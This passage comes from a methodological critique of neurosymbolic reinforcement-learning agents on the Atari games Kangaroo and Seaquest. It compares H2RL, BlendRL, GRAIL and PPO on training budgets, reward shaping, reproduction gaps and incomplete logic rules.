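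The amount of training also differs. Ye and colleagues list 40 million decisions for their agents and use the same settings for the skills. If each of the five *Kangaroo* skills, the joint training and the final stage all used that many, the final agent depends on 280 million decisions, seven times as many as ordinary PPO. A fair comparison would give ordinary PPO the same amount of training, though that alone might not get it out of the corner.

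BlendRL provides some evidence about rules without pretrained skills, because its rules choose joystick moves directly. Its agents averaged several rescues per episode in the tests for GRAIL, but they had a head start on the climb and received the 20-to-1 reward. The decision-tree agents from 2024 reached the joey with a shaped reward and no hand-written rules for climbing, so such rules are not necessary. No experiment here tests whether rules are sufficient without help from the reward or the starting position.

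| Method | Rules | Help from the reward | Help from the game |
|---|---|---|---|
| BlendRL | Choose joystick moves during play | Possibly 20 for the goal and 1 for other events | Random starts, no falling coconuts |
| GRAIL | Choose joystick moves during play | First only the goal, then 20 to 1 | First no enemies, then random starts and no falling coconuts |
| H2RL | Choose skills during training | Separate rewards for each skill | Modified games for training the skills |

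A cleaner experiment would test rules, shaped rewards, and modified games separately and in every combination, including none, for eight training setups in all. Every agent would get the same total number of decisions and take its final test in the same unmodified game. The existing results support H2RL as a whole much better than they support any one part of it.

### Why BlendRL's scores disagree

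H2RL's advantage over BlendRL depends on a BlendRL agent that did far worse than the original. Ye and colleagues retrained BlendRL for their comparison, along with NUDGE, an older method whose policy consists only of logic rules. The table compares their averages with those Shindo and colleagues reported.

| Agent and game | BlendRL paper | H2RL paper |
|---|---|---|
| BlendRL, *Kangaroo* | 12,619 | 1,482 |
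| BlendRL, *Seaquest* | 4,204 | 117 |
| BlendRL, *Donkey Kong* | 3,541 | 85 |
| NUDGE, *Kangaroo* | 3,058 | 404 |
| NUDGE, *Seaquest* | 64 | 63 |
| PPO, *Kangaroo* | 790 | 14,592 |
| PPO, *Seaquest* | 837 | 3,247 |

Some of the gap in *Kangaroo* could come from the game settings. The original BlendRL agents started at random positions and faced no falling coconuts, which made the joey easier to reach. Ye and colleagues state that all agents in their comparison had identical settings, but the only setting they describe is that the first level repeats. If their kangaroo always started at the bottom with coconuts falling, both rule-based agents had a harder task than the original BlendRL agents did.

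This can't explain *Seaquest*, because the original BlendRL experiments used the unmodified game. The new average of 117 points is one thirty-sixth of the original average and lower than the 215.5 points that random play earns. Shindo and colleagues obtained 4,706 points when they tested BlendRL on *Seaquest* for GRAIL. That is much closer to the original result, but the GRAIL and original BlendRL studies share authors and software.

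The training settings also differed. Both papers list the same discount factor, learning rate and PPO clipping range, but the original ran 512 copies of the game for 20 million decisions, while the H2RL paper lists 128 copies for 40 million. With 128 decisions per copy in each round, the original made about 305 updates and the re-run made 2,441, each using a quarter as much data. Shindo and colleagues credit a significant improvement in performance to their memory-efficient reasoning program, which let them run more than 500 copies in *Seaquest* instead of about 100. Using fewer copies may therefore have hurt BlendRL, though it would be surprising if this alone pushed it below random play.

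An error in the re-run or a different unit of reward is also possible. If the 117 in *Seaquest* were a count of clipped rewards, for example, it could correspond to more than 2,000 game points. The published figures are not enough to tell. Until someone runs both methods from their released code under the same conditions, H2RL's lead over BlendRL is much less certain than its lead over ordinary PPO in *Kangaroo*, which the floor rates also support.

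### When the rules are incomplete

In *Seaquest*, pretraining with logic made the neural agents score worse:

| Method | Ordinary training | After pretraining with logic |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 3,247 | 1,802 |
| DQN | 3,259 | 1,966 |
| C51 | 4,381 | 2,774 |

The pretrained agents scored between 37 and 45 per cent less than the ordinary ones. A lower score would be acceptable if they delivered more divers, but the paper reports no deliveries. Further training raised the PPO version's score to 4,759, above ordinary PPO, though this agent also had more training overall. Ye and colleagues suggest that poor rules or poorly defined skills may explain the lower scores.

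The published *Seaquest* rules for surfacing and collecting divers don't cover the case where oxygen is low and no diver is aboard. The manager selects surfacing only if oxygen is low, at least one diver is aboard and the submarine is not below an enemy. It selects collecting a diver only if oxygen is high. With low oxygen and no diver, the only rules that can still apply are those for shooting an enemy and for waiting below one. The gate makes this worse by favouring the logic side when oxygen is low. The manager can therefore lead the agent into the behaviour that the method was supposed to prevent.

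BlendRL's rules have a different fault in the same situation. They send the submarine up whenever oxygen is low, without checking that a diver is aboard, although the player loses a submarine by surfacing without a diver. After training, its action rules also have nearly equal weights (0.21 to 0.24), so going up for air has no priority over going down for a diver. A better rule would make the agent pick up a first diver while it still had enough air to surface. Nobody has reported how often agents get into this situation, so this gap in the rules is only a possible cause of the low scores.

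A bad rule can keep affecting an agent's behavior after researchers remove it. Ye and colleagues warn that flawed rules may lead an agent to follow a poor strategy rigidly, and that later neural training may have trouble overriding it. PPO can get stuck in a habit learned from a rule, just as it can in one learned from punching monkeys. Once the rules are gone, no one can find the fault by reading them, because it is in the network's weights.

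Keeping the rules also has drawbacks. BlendRL needs an accurate list of objects at every decision. When Shindo and colleagues hid each object with a probability of 10 to 50 per cent during testing, the agents' returns fell. If a monkey is missing from the list, the blending module may give control to the logic policy, which can't punch. H2RL's final agent, by contrast, needs only the screen images and runs as fast as any other neural network of its size.

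Rules about ladders, however, might carry over to a new layout. Shindo and colleagues moved the ladders in *Kangaroo* and report that BlendRL could still complete the task. H2RL's final agent has no such rules and trained only on the first level. The positions that earned the climbing skill its reward of 20 also belong to that level, so the agent might have to learn the second and third screens almost from scratch.
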